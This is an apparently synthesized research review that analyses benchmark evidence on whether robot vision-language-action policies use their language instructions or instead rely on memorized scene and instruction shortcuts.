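This explains how π0.5 could score 81.5% on Goal, about eight times the maximum for a policy that ignores the text. It must have used the remaining words, as a lookup policy would. With random sentences, which contain no clue to the task, all four policies fell to between 4.0% and 12.0%.

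Jiang and colleagues also tested the four policies on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for a two-armed robot. There they took the object names from each task's records, including multi-word names, so the replacement was probably more thorough. Random nouns lowered π0.5's success from 72.8% to 60.3%, and random sentences lowered it to 48.9%. With random sentences, the four policies still completed the original task in 48.4% to 59.6% of trials. When the clutter, lighting, textures and viewpoint also varied, the range was 38.8% to 48.6%.

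Success in this condition isn't obviously desirable, since an instruction that mentions only a rusty trophy doesn't specify the original task. Whether policies hold still in such cases is a separate test.

### Why a fall in success doesn't show grounding

Doing badly without its instruction does not show that a policy is grounded. A grounded policy would fail, but a lookup policy usually would too. A policy that never used the meaning of the words could also fail, because unfamiliar text disturbs the network's computation and spoils the movement.

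π0.5's result on the Object suite suggests that something more than missing information is at work. Lian and colleagues' vision-only policy got 99.6% there, so the camera images contain everything a robot needs to do these ten tasks. π0.5 received the same kind of images and managed 56.6% with an empty instruction. The two networks are different, and π0.5 may have learned to rely on text that it could have done without. Still, its loss of more than 40 points can't be a measure of how much the tasks require language.

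The two WAMs also suggest that the drop under random sentences doesn't measure how much each suite depends on the instruction. If it did, both models should drop sharply in the same suites. Both do on Goal, but FastWAM loses 13 points on Object and about 61 on Spatial, while LingBot-VA loses about 50 on Object and 23 on Spatial. The scene determines the task in both Object and Spatial, so the differences probably have more to do with how each network reacts to strange sentences.

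Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest case of disruption in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*. They replaced words in LIBERO instructions with a mask marker, at four increasing rates. π0 succeeded in 25.2% of trials with no text at all, but in only 7.8% under the heaviest masking, even though a masked instruction can still contain a few of the original words. The markers themselves must therefore have interfered. π0.5 did not show this effect, scoring 55.5% under the heaviest masking, 50.1% with no text and 46.9% with "Do something".

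Zhan and colleagues then fine-tuned π0 on many rewordings of each instruction. Its score under the same heaviest masking rose from 7.8% to 52.8%, and its score with a blank instruction rose from 25.2% to 41.9%. Better use of the surviving words may have contributed to the first gain, but it cannot explain the second, because a blank instruction has no words. At least part of the original loss therefore came from π0's low tolerance of unusual input.

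π0.5's results on Spatial help to separate the names of objects from the rest of the sentence. The words "bowl" and "plate" are on Jiang and colleagues' list, so random nouns did remove the main objects from these instructions, and π0.5 still succeeded in 99.0% of trials. Replacing the whole sentence brought it down to 66.4%. That drop of about 33 points can't be due to the missing names of the bowl and plate, because those were already gone. What the random sentence took away in addition was the familiar wording around them ("pick up the black … and place it on the …"), along with words for where the bowl was.

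It's also unclear how many of these failures came from choosing the wrong object. Most of the tests report only the success rate, but Fang and colleagues plotted where π0.5 closed its gripper in 50 trials of pick-and-place tasks in Spatial scenes. With no instruction, the grasps still clustered mainly around the object required by the original training task, so some of π0.5's failures with an empty instruction may have come from mishandling the right object.

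A drop in success when the instruction is scrambled is weak evidence that a policy's actions depend on the instructed object. LingBot-VA loses half its successes on Object when it receives a random sentence, but in Jiang and colleagues' target-replacement test, it almost never goes to another object in the scene when the instruction names that object.

### Why tolerance of paraphrase is a different property

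Paraphrasing an instruction doesn't change the correct action, so a policy can pass a paraphrase test without using the words. Removing the instruction helps to detect this. Fei and colleagues ran their blank-instruction test because rewritten instructions had lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success only from 97.1% to 81.5%, and they wanted to know whether the model understood the rewrites, matched a few keywords, or largely ignored the text. Its score on the Object suite was unchanged without any text, which supports the last explanation for that suite.

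Scrambling the word order gives an equally ambiguous result. When Zhan and colleagues shuffled the words of each instruction, π0.5 scored 95.2%, within 0.1 percentage points of its score with the original order. It scored 95.5% with simple paraphrases. In three of the four suites, the scene alone would have been enough to identify the task, and in Goal the shuffled words usually still identify it.

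Paraphrase tests are more informative on Goal, where a policy has to get the task from the text. Zhan and colleagues rewrote the Goal instructions in five ways. π0.5 still scored 95.0% when they substituted similar words or phrases and 93.2% when they added irrelevant remarks. It fell to 68.6% when the instruction also mentioned objects the robot should ignore. Its lowest score, 30.4%, came from replacing object names with descriptions, such as calling the wine bottle a sealed container for pouring grape-based drinks. π0 scored 7.4% on the same type of rewrite.

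The objects and their positions were the same in all five versions, so the differences come from the wording. π0.5 handles a new sentence as long as it contains familiar names. A policy that finds the named bottle would behave this way, but so would one that uses "wine bottle" to select a remembered movement.

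## What happens when the instruction names a different object in the same scene?

In most target-replacement tests so far, policies fine-tuned on LIBERO have kept going to the training-task object.

### LIBERO-CF

The main benchmark of this kind is LIBERO-CF (CF stands for "counterfactual"). Fang and colleagues load a LIBERO scene in its usual layout and write an instruction for a different task that the robot could carry out there. They give this instruction to a policy fine-tuned on the original LIBERO demonstrations and run 50 trials per task. The "faithful" scores measure how often the gripper touches the instructed object and how often the robot completes the instructed task. The "biased" scores measure the same two things for the training task and its object.

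The 50 tasks form four suites:

- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) names objects that were only background in the original tasks.
- CF-Object (10 tasks) names a different object from the one the robot learned to handle in the scene.
- CF-Long (10 tasks) has longer instructions with new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) names objects that were absent from the fine-tuning data. OOD stands for "out of distribution".

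Fang and colleagues call LIBERO-CF the first counterfactual benchmark for VLAs, though LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus had already included tests that changed the task.

The table gives the percentage of trials in which the gripper touched the instructed object, then the percentage in which it touched the training-task object. The last column gives the average success rates on the instructed task and the training task, in that order.

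| Policy | CF-Spatial | CF-Object | CF-Long | CF-OOD | Average contact | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8 / 84.7 | 2.0 / 99.6 | 4.0 / 62.9 | 6.0 / 87.3 | 4.7 / 83.6 | 0.4 / 78.6 |
| π0 | 70.9 / 37.1 | 6.0 / 59.4 | 20.4 / 83.1 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 28.8 / 63.0 | 9.6 / 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 39.3 / 61.3 | 11.4 / 68.8 | 51.6 / 58.4 | 20.7 / 74.0 | 30.8 / 65.6 | 13.2 / 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 22.1 / 72.1 | 1.4 / 70.4 | about 98 / 23.3 | 27.3 / 58.4 | 37.3 / 56.1 | 13.8 / 39.3 |

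OpenVLA-OFT touched the instructed object in 4.7% of trials and the training-task object in 83.6%. π0.5 did better, touching the instructed object in 30.8% of trials and the training-task object in 65.6%, but it still completed the training task more than four times as often as the instructed one.

The two contact rates can add up to more than 100%, because the gripper can touch both objects in one trial. For π0.5 on CF-Long they add up to 110%, so the gripper touched both objects in at least 10% of those trials. Contact is therefore a lenient measure, since brushing the butter on the way to the soup counts as contact with the butter.

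The averages combine suites with very different results. π0 touched the instructed object in 70.9% of trials on CF-Spatial but in only 6.0% on CF-Object. X-VLA touched it in nearly every trial on CF-Long but almost never on CF-Object. X-VLA's result on CF-Long hardly fits Fang and colleagues' description of its failures as similar to those of the other policies.

For OpenVLA-OFT, naming another object had almost the same effect as leaving the instruction blank. It completed the training task in 97.6% of CF-Object trials, compared with 98.2% of Object trials with an empty instruction. In the Spatial scenes, the rates were 80.7% and 83.2%. π0, by contrast, completed the training task in 45.0% of CF-Object trials but only 26.8% of Object trials with an empty instruction. This is probably because a sentence of familiar form disturbs π0's movements less than missing text does, which would fit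 Zhan and colleagues' results with masked words.

### Why a score below chance is informative

Jiang and colleagues ran a more uniform version of the test on two VLAs and two WAMs. In each of the ten LIBERO-Object scenes, which contain six objects each, they replaced the object's name in the instruction with each of the five alternatives in turn, for example changing "ketchup" to "milk". The table shows the percentage of trials in which each policy went to an object and completed the task with it.

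| Policy | Went to instructed object | Went to training-task object | Completed instructed task | Completed training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 | 11.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 | 0.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 | 1.3 | 84.4 |

All four policies scored below the chance level of about 17%. To see what this implies, suppose the instruction guides the robot to the named object in a share $q$ of trials, and in the rest the robot goes there anyway with probability $b$. The reach rate is then

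$$r = q + (1-q)\,b$$

If the robot chose at random, $b$ would be 1/6 and $r$ would be at least 17%, so a rate of 0.5% means that it consistently chooses something else. The formula also implies that $q$ is at most $r$, so the instruction can have guided π0.5 to the named object in at most 13% of trials.

π0.5 went to the training-task object in 86.5% of trials, compared with the 17% expected from random choice among the six objects. Its choices were therefore not random, even though the rate at which it reached the instructed object, 13%, is close to 17%. Each of the four policies went to either the instructed object or the training-task object in about 98% of trials or more, so the robot almost never went to any of the other four objects.

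π0.5 completed the instructed task in only 11.5% of trials, mostly because it didn't go to the right object. When it did, it succeeded nearly nine times in ten. The two WAMs also kept going to the object from the training task, so learning to predict video did not make them follow the new instruction.

These results don't show that policies chose the object based on the scene's appearance. Because LIBERO-Object has only two target positions, a policy that remembers one location per instruction would often go to the training-task object too. When Zhang and colleagues separated the two locations, π0.5 mostly went to the remembered location. Its 86.5% in Jiang and colleagues' test is strong evidence that it didn't find the instructed object, but reveals little about which shortcut it took.

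### Changing the destination, the description or the action

LangGap extends target replacement to other parts of the instruction. Hou and Zhao wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes and ran them alongside the 40 original tasks, with 20 trials each. They made four kinds of change:

| What changes | Example | New tasks | π0.5's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | pick up the ramekin instead of the bowl | 38 | 29.3% |
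| Destination | put the bowl on the stove instead of the plate | 13 | 0.0% |
| Spatial description | the bowl to the right of the plate instead of the one to the right of the ramekin | 5 | 11.0% |
| Action | open a drawer instead of moving the bowl | 3 | 31.7% |

Overall, π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. It failed all 260 trials with a new destination, but Hou and Zhao's conclusion that it almost completely ignores descriptions of where to put things is too broad. Twelve of the 13 destination tasks use Spatial scenes, where the demonstrations always put the bowl on the plate. On the original Goal tasks, where the robot needs the instruction to determine what to do, the same π0.5 succeeded in 97.0% of trials. It can use the instruction for trained combinations but failed on untrained ones, including the single new destination task in Goal.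 Chen and colleagues' result suggests that it carries out the original placement in such trials, since their standard π0.5 did so in 29 of 30.

The results for changing the object depend heavily on the suite. In Hou and Zhao's tests, π0.5 succeeded in 1.9% of trials in Spatial scenes, 33.8% in Goal and 37.7% in Object. The Object figure is much higher than those from the other two tests in LIBERO-Object scenes, where Fang and colleagues measured 5.8% and Jiang and colleagues 11.5%. Hou and Zhao attribute many of the successes in their tests to instructions that happen to match training patterns. If they are right, success rates depend heavily on the choice of replacement pairs, since some pairs let a lookup policy succeed. The groups may also have used different checkpoints. Hou and Zhao report only success rates for these tests, so it's unclear how many failed trials ended at the training-task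 object.

Their other baselines scored even lower on the new tasks, with 8.6% for π0, 6.4% for SmolVLA and 2.7% for π0-FAST, a variant of π0. But these policies succeeded in less than half of the trials on the original tasks, where Fang and colleagues' copy of π0 reached 94.2%. Part of each low score must come from a general lack of skill, so the three figures are weak evidence of how well the policies follow instructions.

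### Attraction or inability?

A robot told to pick up the ramekin might go to the bowl because it can't find or grasp the ramekin, or because it is drawn more strongly to the bowl. Fang and colleagues ran a control that helps separate these explanations. When they removed the training-task object from the CF-Spatial scenes, average contact with the instructed object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%.

Removing the training-task object raised π0's rate of contact with the instructed object from 70.9% to 92.7%, eliminating three-quarters of its misses. π0.5's rate rose from 39.3% to 68.5%, eliminating about half of its misses. OpenVLA-OFT's rate rose only from 6.8% to 31.9%. It still missed the instructed object in more than two-thirds of trials after the training-task object was removed, so attraction to that object can't be the only cause of its failures.

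π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Neither the robot's skills nor the instructions had changed, so π0.5 already had the skill to complete many of the tasks it had failed.

The control doesn't prove that the robot used the instruction once the distracting object was gone. A policy that ignores the instruction may default to another object, and it would score whenever the instruction named that object. Naming each remaining object in turn would show whether the policy uses the instruction, since only a policy that does would go to different objects in the same reduced scene. Fang and colleagues also ran the control only in Spatial scenes, although contact with the instructed object was lowest in the Object scenes for all four policies.

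### Is the new instruction simply unfamiliar?

One objection to all of these tests is that the policy never received the new instruction in that scene during fine-tuning. Its failure might then reflect a small training set rather than a general tendency to ignore language. Interpreting the failure therefore requires knowing which part of the combination of instruction and scene is new to the policy.

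Every object named in Jiang and colleagues' test also appears in the training set, and so do most of the instructions. For example, the instruction to put the milk in the basket is the training instruction for another Object task. In that case, only the pairing of the instruction with the scene is new, and a policy that locates the milk visually should be able to handle it.

Results on LIBERO-CF suggest that unfamiliar objects aren't the main reason policies fail to touch the instructed object. All four policies touched it more often on CF-OOD, which uses objects missing from the fine-tuning data, than on CF-Object. π0.5, for example, touched it in 20.7% of CF-OOD trials and 11.4% of CF-Object trials. This is only a rough check, because the scenes also differ in other ways.

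The paired scores rule out another version of the objection, that the strange instruction disrupts the robot's movements altogether. OpenVLA-OFT completed the training task in 78.6% of trials, so its control of the arm was mostly intact. However, the policy may still be failing to interpret the new combination and falling back on the scene's usual task, much as it does with an empty instruction.

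The removal control took the training-task object out of the scene but left the instruction just as unfamiliar, and π0.5 completed more than twice as many tasks. Unfamiliar wording alone therefore can't explain why it failed those additional tasks when the object was present. It might still explain some of the remaining failures, and so might the skill that a new object requires. To answer the objection fully, researchers would have to train a policy on many instructions in the same scene, so that choosing between objects there was familiar.

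### Sixteen trained tasks in one scene

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, took this approach. They built 75 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, recorded 50 demonstrations of each, and fine-tuned nine policies on all of them. The tasks share only six starting arrangements. Four of these have 16 tasks each, and the other two have seven and four. The entropy of the task given the scene is therefore

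$$H(T \mid s) = \tfrac{64}{75}\log_2 16 + \tfrac{7}{75}\log_2 7 + \tfrac{4}{75}\log_2 4 \approx 3.78 \text{ bits}$$

For the four standard LIBERO suites the average is 0.88 bits, nearly all of it from Goal.

The tasks fall into four families. In the first, instructions identify blocks by their position relative to other objects, and in the second, by colour, size or shape. The third specifies the route and final orientation of a slab. The fourth uses simple logic, such as "if A, then do B, otherwise do C". Guo and colleagues test each family on the trained tasks, with objects swapped but the instruction kept, with the instruction changed but the layout kept, and with both changed. The demonstrations include every movement the robot needs.

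Each stage of a task gets two scores. The intent score measures whether the robot chooses the right object, place, route or branch, even if its attempt then fails. The execution score measures whether it completes the stage. The table gives intent scores, in per cent, for the two families that depend most on choosing the right object.

| Policy and task family | As trained | Objects swapped | New wording | Both changed |
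|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, position | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 |
| π0.5, colour, size or shape | 100.0 | 77.5 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| π0, position | 98.2 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 15.7 |
| π0, colour, size or shape | 95.6 | 77.5 | 36.3 | 35.2 |
| FastWAM, position | 83.1 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 41.9 |
| FastWAM, colour, size or shape | 82.5 | 32.0 | 24.8 | 18.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, position | 9.8 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, colour, size or shape | 28.9 | 23.3 | 10.2 | 18.9 |

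On the trained tasks, the instruction determines what π0.5 does. When the instruction was empty, its completion rate on the position tasks fell from 98.8% to 6.3%, which is what a policy would get by always doing the same one of the 16 tasks. So a current VLA can learn to go to different objects in one scene when the demonstrations cover each choice.

The drop in performance with new wording suggests that π0.5 learned much of this by memorizing which movement goes with each instruction. In one example, the training instruction calls a small red cube the "rightmost cube", and the test instruction calls it the "red cube". The object and the required movement are the same, and both "red" and "cube" occur in other training instructions. In one of the position tasks, the training instruction describes a block as "to the right of the red ball", and the test instruction describes the same block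 as "to the left of the red cylinder". A policy that matches new instructions to memorized ones might well go to the wrong block, because it was also trained on "the block in front of the red cylinder", which shares more words with the new instruction.

OpenVLA-OFT never learned the trained tasks properly, so its low scores with swapped objects or new wording are almost no evidence of how well it generalises. The fine-tuning setup may have caused the poor learning, since the same type of model scored 97.9% on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal.

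Guo and colleagues tested whether π0.5 just needed more training. Using only the tasks on colour, size and shape, they increased the demonstrations per task from 25 to 50 and the number of phrasings from one to five, and tripled the training steps. The intent score with new wording stayed between 31.5% and 37.8%, while the score on the trained tasks ranged from 86.4% to 93.6%.

RoboFollow did not vary the layout during training, and objects moved by only a centimetre or two between demonstrations of the same arrangement, so a policy could still learn one movement per instruction. RoboFollow therefore leaves this instruction shortcut available, as LIBERO-Goal does, although its training removes the scene shortcut. When the researchers swapped objects in the position tasks, six of the nine policies got an intent score of zero.

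Choosing the right object is only part of following an instruction. In RoboFollow's route tasks, one test replaces "avoid passing over the red slab" with "pass over the green slab", which in that layout means the same route. π0.5's completion rate fell from 81.3% on the trained tasks to 0.0% on the reworded ones, where none of the nine policies exceeded 2%. *RoboInF* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests such details more broadly, with eight tasks and six to twelve instructions for each starting state. The instructions differ in the order of switches, the route, the angle to which the robot should open something, or the part of a lid it should touch. The policies π0.5 and OpenWAM and the general-purpose models GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-Flash all completed tasks more often than they met every condition in the instruction.

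## What happens when the named object is moved?

When researchers move the named object in LIBERO, often by swapping it with another, most released VLAs still send the arm to where the object was during training and close the gripper on whatever is there. π0.5 sometimes finds the moved object, mainly when it hasn't moved far.

### LIBERO-PRO and its first results

In the standard LIBERO evaluation, the instruction, objects, background and goal are the same as in the demonstrations. The starting positions differ so little that Zhou and colleagues call the variation imperceptible. Their benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, came out in October 2025 and makes five kinds of larger change to the same tasks:

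- Object: a different colour, texture or size
- Position: different starting positions, for example with two objects swapped
- Semantic: a paraphrase of the instruction
- Task: a different target or action, with a goal to match
- Environment: a different background or different lighting

Zhou and colleagues ran π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA, the model OpenVLA-OFT builds on, for 50 trials per task. All three policies succeeded in over 90% of trials on the original tasks but nearly always failed after Position and Task changes. On the Goal suite, however, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of trials after a Position change, while the other two never did. When the researchers moved an object progressively farther, OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding beyond 0.2 units and π0.5 beyond about 0.4. If the units are metres, these limits are 20 cm and about 40 cm.

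Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies recall action sequences and layouts from training rather than locating objects while running. Success rates alone can't establish this, because picking up the wrong object and closing the gripper on empty air both count as failures. For the Task changes, later runs are more reliable, because the benchmark's released code had a fault in how it delivered new instructions.

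### Nuisance and counterfactual changes

LIBERO-PRO's changes include both nuisance changes ($\Delta_a = 0$) and counterfactual changes ($\Delta_a = 1$), which require a different action. Chen and colleagues add a second indicator for what an idealised lookup policy would do:

$$\Delta_k = \mathbf{1}\big[k(\ell') \neq k(\ell)\big]$$

As before, $k(\ell)$ is the index of the training instruction closest to $\ell$, so $\Delta_k$ is 1 if the new wording makes the policy switch to a different memorized movement.

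| Change | $\Delta_k$ | $\Delta_a$ | Type | What a lookup policy does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0 | 0 | nuisance | repeats the old movement, which still works |
| Object | 0 | 0 | nuisance | repeats the old movement, which usually still works |
| Position | 0 | 1 | counterfactual | repeats the old movement, which now fails |
| Task | 0 or 1 | 1 | counterfactual | repeats the old movement or switches to another remembered one |

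Chen and colleagues tested the official π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 checkpoints on four changes, with 500 trials for each score. They left out a fifth, Environment, which would be another nuisance change, because the public release lacks the necessary files. Each table cell gives the success rate of π0.5 and then that of GR00T N1.7, in per cent. They call the Position change "Swap".

| Suite | Original | Semantic | Object | Position (Swap) | Task |
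|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4 / 93.6 | 98.0 / 88.8 | 98.0 / 93.0 | 46.6 / 1.2 | 53.0 / 51.4 |
| Object | 98.6 / 95.6 | 99.0 / 97.6 | 94.4 / 86.0 | 18.2 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 9.0 |
| Goal | 96.4 / 94.2 | 94.6 / 93.8 | 88.8 / 76.0 | 34.2 / 2.2 | 21.2 / 10.0 |
| Long | 91.8 / 89.0 | 90.8 / 88.4 | 66.8 / 54.6 | 9.4 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 10.2 |

In every suite, both policies scored lower after either counterfactual change than after either nuisance change, and each counterfactual score was at least 42 points below the score on the original tasks. A single robustness score would not show this difference, because π0.5's 59% average over the four kinds of change combines about 91% on the nuisance changes with 26% on the counterfactual ones. Nuisance changes can still be difficult. On Long, new object appearances lowered π0.5's score by 25 points and GR00T's by 34.

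The new tasks were possible, despite the low Task scores. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that reads the object's name from the instruction and gets the object's true position from the simulator. It completed 90 of 100 trials of the Object suite's Task tests, where π0.5 succeeded 11.0% of the time.

GR00T's results on Spatial show that the Task and Position tests can give very different results. It succeeded in 51.4% of trials with a new instruction but in only 1.2% after a position swap, though a policy that located the described bowl should be able to do both. Zhang and colleagues' Task tests on other policies suggest a possible explanation. In six of the ten Spatial scenes, π0-FAST went to the newly described bowl in all 50 trials, while in three others it almost never did. A policy that had learned one location for each instruction would produce this pattern if, in those six scenes,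 the described bowl was in the same place as when the policy was trained on that instruction.

A score near 10% may come mostly from one task in ten. In the Object suite, π0 and π0-FAST went to the newly named object in every trial of one scene and in no trial of the other nine. In Goal, nearly all the successes of OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA came from "turn off the stove", which differs by one word from a trained instruction. GR00T's scores of 9% to 10% could have the same explanation.

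The two groups' measurements of π0.5 agree closely. Both ran the Position and Task changes on Spatial, Object and Goal, and their success rates differ by at most 2.2 points on each of the six combinations.

### What the robot does instead

To find out what a policy does when it fails, Chen and colleagues made targeted changes to LIBERO tasks and ran π0.5 on them 381 times. An annotator compared each run with the original task, the changed request and the other demonstrated tasks. In 69% of runs, the robot fell back on familiar behaviour, following the original task in 200 runs, another demonstrated task in 59 and a mixture in 5. It followed or nearly followed the changed request in 27% of runs, and its movements were incoherent in the remaining 4%.

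A second annotator independently labelled 117 of the runs. The two annotators agreed on whether a run was familiar in 91% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1). Chen and colleagues also compared 99 familiar Goal runs with the recorded demonstrations. In 87 of them, the most similar demonstration belonged to the task the annotator had named.

The table gives the number of runs with each outcome. It omits two small groups with 15 runs between them.

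| Suite and change | Original task | Another task | Mixture | Changed request | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, new verb | 27 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Goal, new object | 12 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Goal, new destination | 6 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Goal, several of these at once | 7 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Long, new object | 24 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Long, new destination | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial, new object | 24 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
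| Spatial, new destination | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial, new description of the bowl's location | 1 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 5 |
| Object, target swapped with another object | 25 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Object, target moved by 10 cm | 0 | 4 | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| Object, swapped and moved | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overall percentages depend on which changes the researchers chose to include. Most of the runs that followed the changed request come from two groups, the 10 cm moves and the new location descriptions, in which a familiar behaviour can still be correct. Of the other 291 runs, 87% showed a familiar behaviour and 10% followed the request.

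The clearest evidence that the instruction matters comes from Goal. When several parts of the instruction changed at once, π0.5 carried out a different demonstrated task in 21 of 30 runs. All ten Goal tasks start from the same arrangement, so the changed wording probably caused the switch. Shared words partly explain which task π0.5 switched to. In 45 runs where it switched to another Goal task, a simple word-matching method identified that task in 22, compared with four or five expected by chance.

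In Spatial and Long, π0.5 almost always did the original task when the instruction named a new destination. Either shortcut could produce this result, because the scene is the same as in the original task and an instruction that differs only in its destination may still be closest to the original one.

GR00T N1.7 behaved similarly on the same 381 tests. It followed familiar behaviours in 73% of runs and followed or nearly followed the changed request in 14%. Its movements were incoherent in the remaining 13%, mostly on Goal.

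### Accurate movements towards the wrong object

Runs in the Object suite help to separate choosing an object from tracking it. When Chen and colleagues swapped the target with another object, π0.5 went to the target's original position and took the wrong object in 25 of 30 runs. When they only moved the target by 10 cm, the policy followed it in 25 of 30 runs. The second result would look like action grounding if it were reported alone.

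The researchers then combined the two changes. Suppose the instruction names the soup, but the experimenter has swapped the soup and the butter, then moved the butter 10 cm to one side of the soup's training position. A policy that replays fixed coordinates would miss the butter, while a policy that finds the named object would go to the soup. In all nine such runs, π0.5 smoothly tracked the object in the butter's role to its shifted position and picked it up.

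Nine runs are a small sample, but the result fits the two larger groups. π0.5 uses its cameras to steer towards an object near the place learned in training, but the name in the instruction doesn't determine which object that is. Zhou and colleagues' claim that policies don't locate objects while running is therefore too strong, at least for π0.5. A small move is also a weak test of grounding, because a policy that grasps whatever is nearby will pass if the named object is still the closest one to its training place.

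### Separating the two shortcuts in six VLAs

Zhang and colleagues combined a position swap with target replacement because the two shortcuts can't be distinguished by a swap alone. They used the five Object scenes in which the shortcuts would send the gripper to different places, and recorded where it first closed.

They tested six VLAs, including TurboVLA, which is designed to run in real time on a consumer graphics card. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the gripper first closed at each place. The remaining trials ended elsewhere. Each test had 100 trials for OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA and 200 for the others.

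| Policy | Position: training place | Position: moved object | Target replacement: scene's usual target | Target replacement: named object's training place | Target replacement: named object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 100 | 0 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 99.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| π0 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
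| π0.5 | 60.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

Five of the six policies look the same after the position swap, but target replacement splits all six into two groups. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly kept going to the scene's usual target (the scene shortcut). π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the newly named object had been in training (the instruction shortcut).

Differences in training data may explain part of this split. The OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA checkpoints in this test were specific to the Object suite, where the scene alone identifies the task, so they never needed the instruction. The π checkpoints cover all four suites, including Goal, where the instruction is necessary.

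But training on all four suites didn't remove OpenVLA-OFT's scene shortcut. In LIBERO-PRO's Task tests on the Object suite, a four-suite checkpoint never went to the newly named object first in 500 trials. In two Spatial scenes, however, the same checkpoint went to the newly described bowl in every trial. Each scene's new instruction closely matches the other scene's original instruction. If the two scenes look alike, OpenVLA-OFT would have had to use the instructions to fit the demonstrations there.

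### Reach and success after a position change

Zhang and colleagues also ran LIBERO-PRO's full Position tests on three suites, with 500 trials for each policy on each suite. Each cell gives the reach rate, then the success rate, in per cent.

| Policy | Object | Goal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.2 / 0.6 | 29.6 / 0.0 | 85.4 / 27.6 |
| SmolVLA | 0.0 / 0.0 | 24.8 / 0.0 | 88.8 / 0.0 |
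| TurboVLA | 0.8 / 0.2 | 31.6 / 1.0 | 71.2 / 16.2 |
| π0-FAST | 0.0 / 0.0 | 48.6 / 4.6 | 90.0 / 29.0 |
| π0 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 22.8 / 14.0 | 90.0 / 8.4 |
| π0.5 | 22.0 / 16.6 | 75.8 / 33.2 | 90.0 / 45.2 |

On Object, only π0.5 reached the moved target more than occasionally. Its reach rate averaged 22.0% but varied widely by object. It reached the cream cheese in every trial, the butter in 50%, the soup in 42% and the orange juice in 28%, but never reached the other six objects. The swap had moved the cream cheese and the butter to the suite's other target position, where a familiar movement could have reached them. Without the five tasks that have this problem, π0.5's reach rate is 14.0% and its success rate is 8.8%.

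The high reach rates on Spatial are weaker evidence of grounding than they appear. π0 and π0-FAST reached the target in 90% of trials on Spatial, but neither ever reached a moved object on Object. The Spatial changes may have left the bowl close to the familiar path, or moved the destination instead of the bowl, which Chen and colleagues note can happen in this test.

Success rates are also a limited measure of grounding. In six of the 20 Goal and Spatial tasks, no policy that Zhang and colleagues tested succeeded, even those with extra training meant to correct such failures. In five of those six, π0.5 reached the target in at least 60% of trials, so choosing the wrong object can't be the main reason it failed them.

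### The effect of distance

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues moved the bowl, the cream cheese and the wine bottle in the Goal scene to six new positions each. They left their training positions empty, so no other object could attract the arm there. The table gives reach rates as percentages, with 40 trials per policy in each of the first two columns and 100 in the last.

| Policy | Moved less than 20 cm | Moved 20–30 cm | Moved more than 30 cm |
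|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100 | 55 | 24 |
| π0-FAST | 80 | 50 | 3 |
| π0 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

π0.5's success rates were 47.5%, 57.5% and 6%. For the smallest moves, it always went to the right object but completed fewer than half the tasks, so those failures came from handling the object or placing it.

π0.5's reach fell more steeply when the researchers moved ten objects in the Object suite. It reached the target in 179 of 200 trials within 20 cm, 16 of 143 at 20 to 30 cm, and none of 246 beyond that. LIBERO-PRO's swaps on Object move the target by 18 to 38 cm, mostly beyond the range in which π0.5 is reliable. Chen and colleagues' 10 cm move is well inside it.

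Factors other than distance also matter. In the Goal scene, π0.5 reached the wine bottle in seven of ten trials at one position 41.5 cm from its training position and in none of ten at another position the same distance away. The mix of objects also differs between the distance groups. Three of the four positions under 20 cm are for the cream cheese, and three of the four in the middle group are for the bowl.

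Zhang and colleagues suggest that visual feedback works mainly near the gripper, so it can adjust a movement that already ends close to the object but can't redirect the arm across the table. This fits the swapped-and-moved runs, in which π0.5 tracked the wrong object over a short distance. It would also explain why π0 reached 42.5% of objects that had moved less than 20 cm but never found a swapped one in the Object suite.

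### Two accounts of the same failures

Ignoring language does not fully explain these results. In the target-replacement test, the three π policies went to the newly named object's training place in 545 of 600 trials, whereas a policy that ignored the instruction would have kept going to the scene's usual target. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA did ignore the instruction in those scenes, but OpenVLA-OFT follows the trained instructions on Goal, so even its behaviour depends on what the training data required. π0.5 also uses vision, since it can follow an object that has moved a short way.

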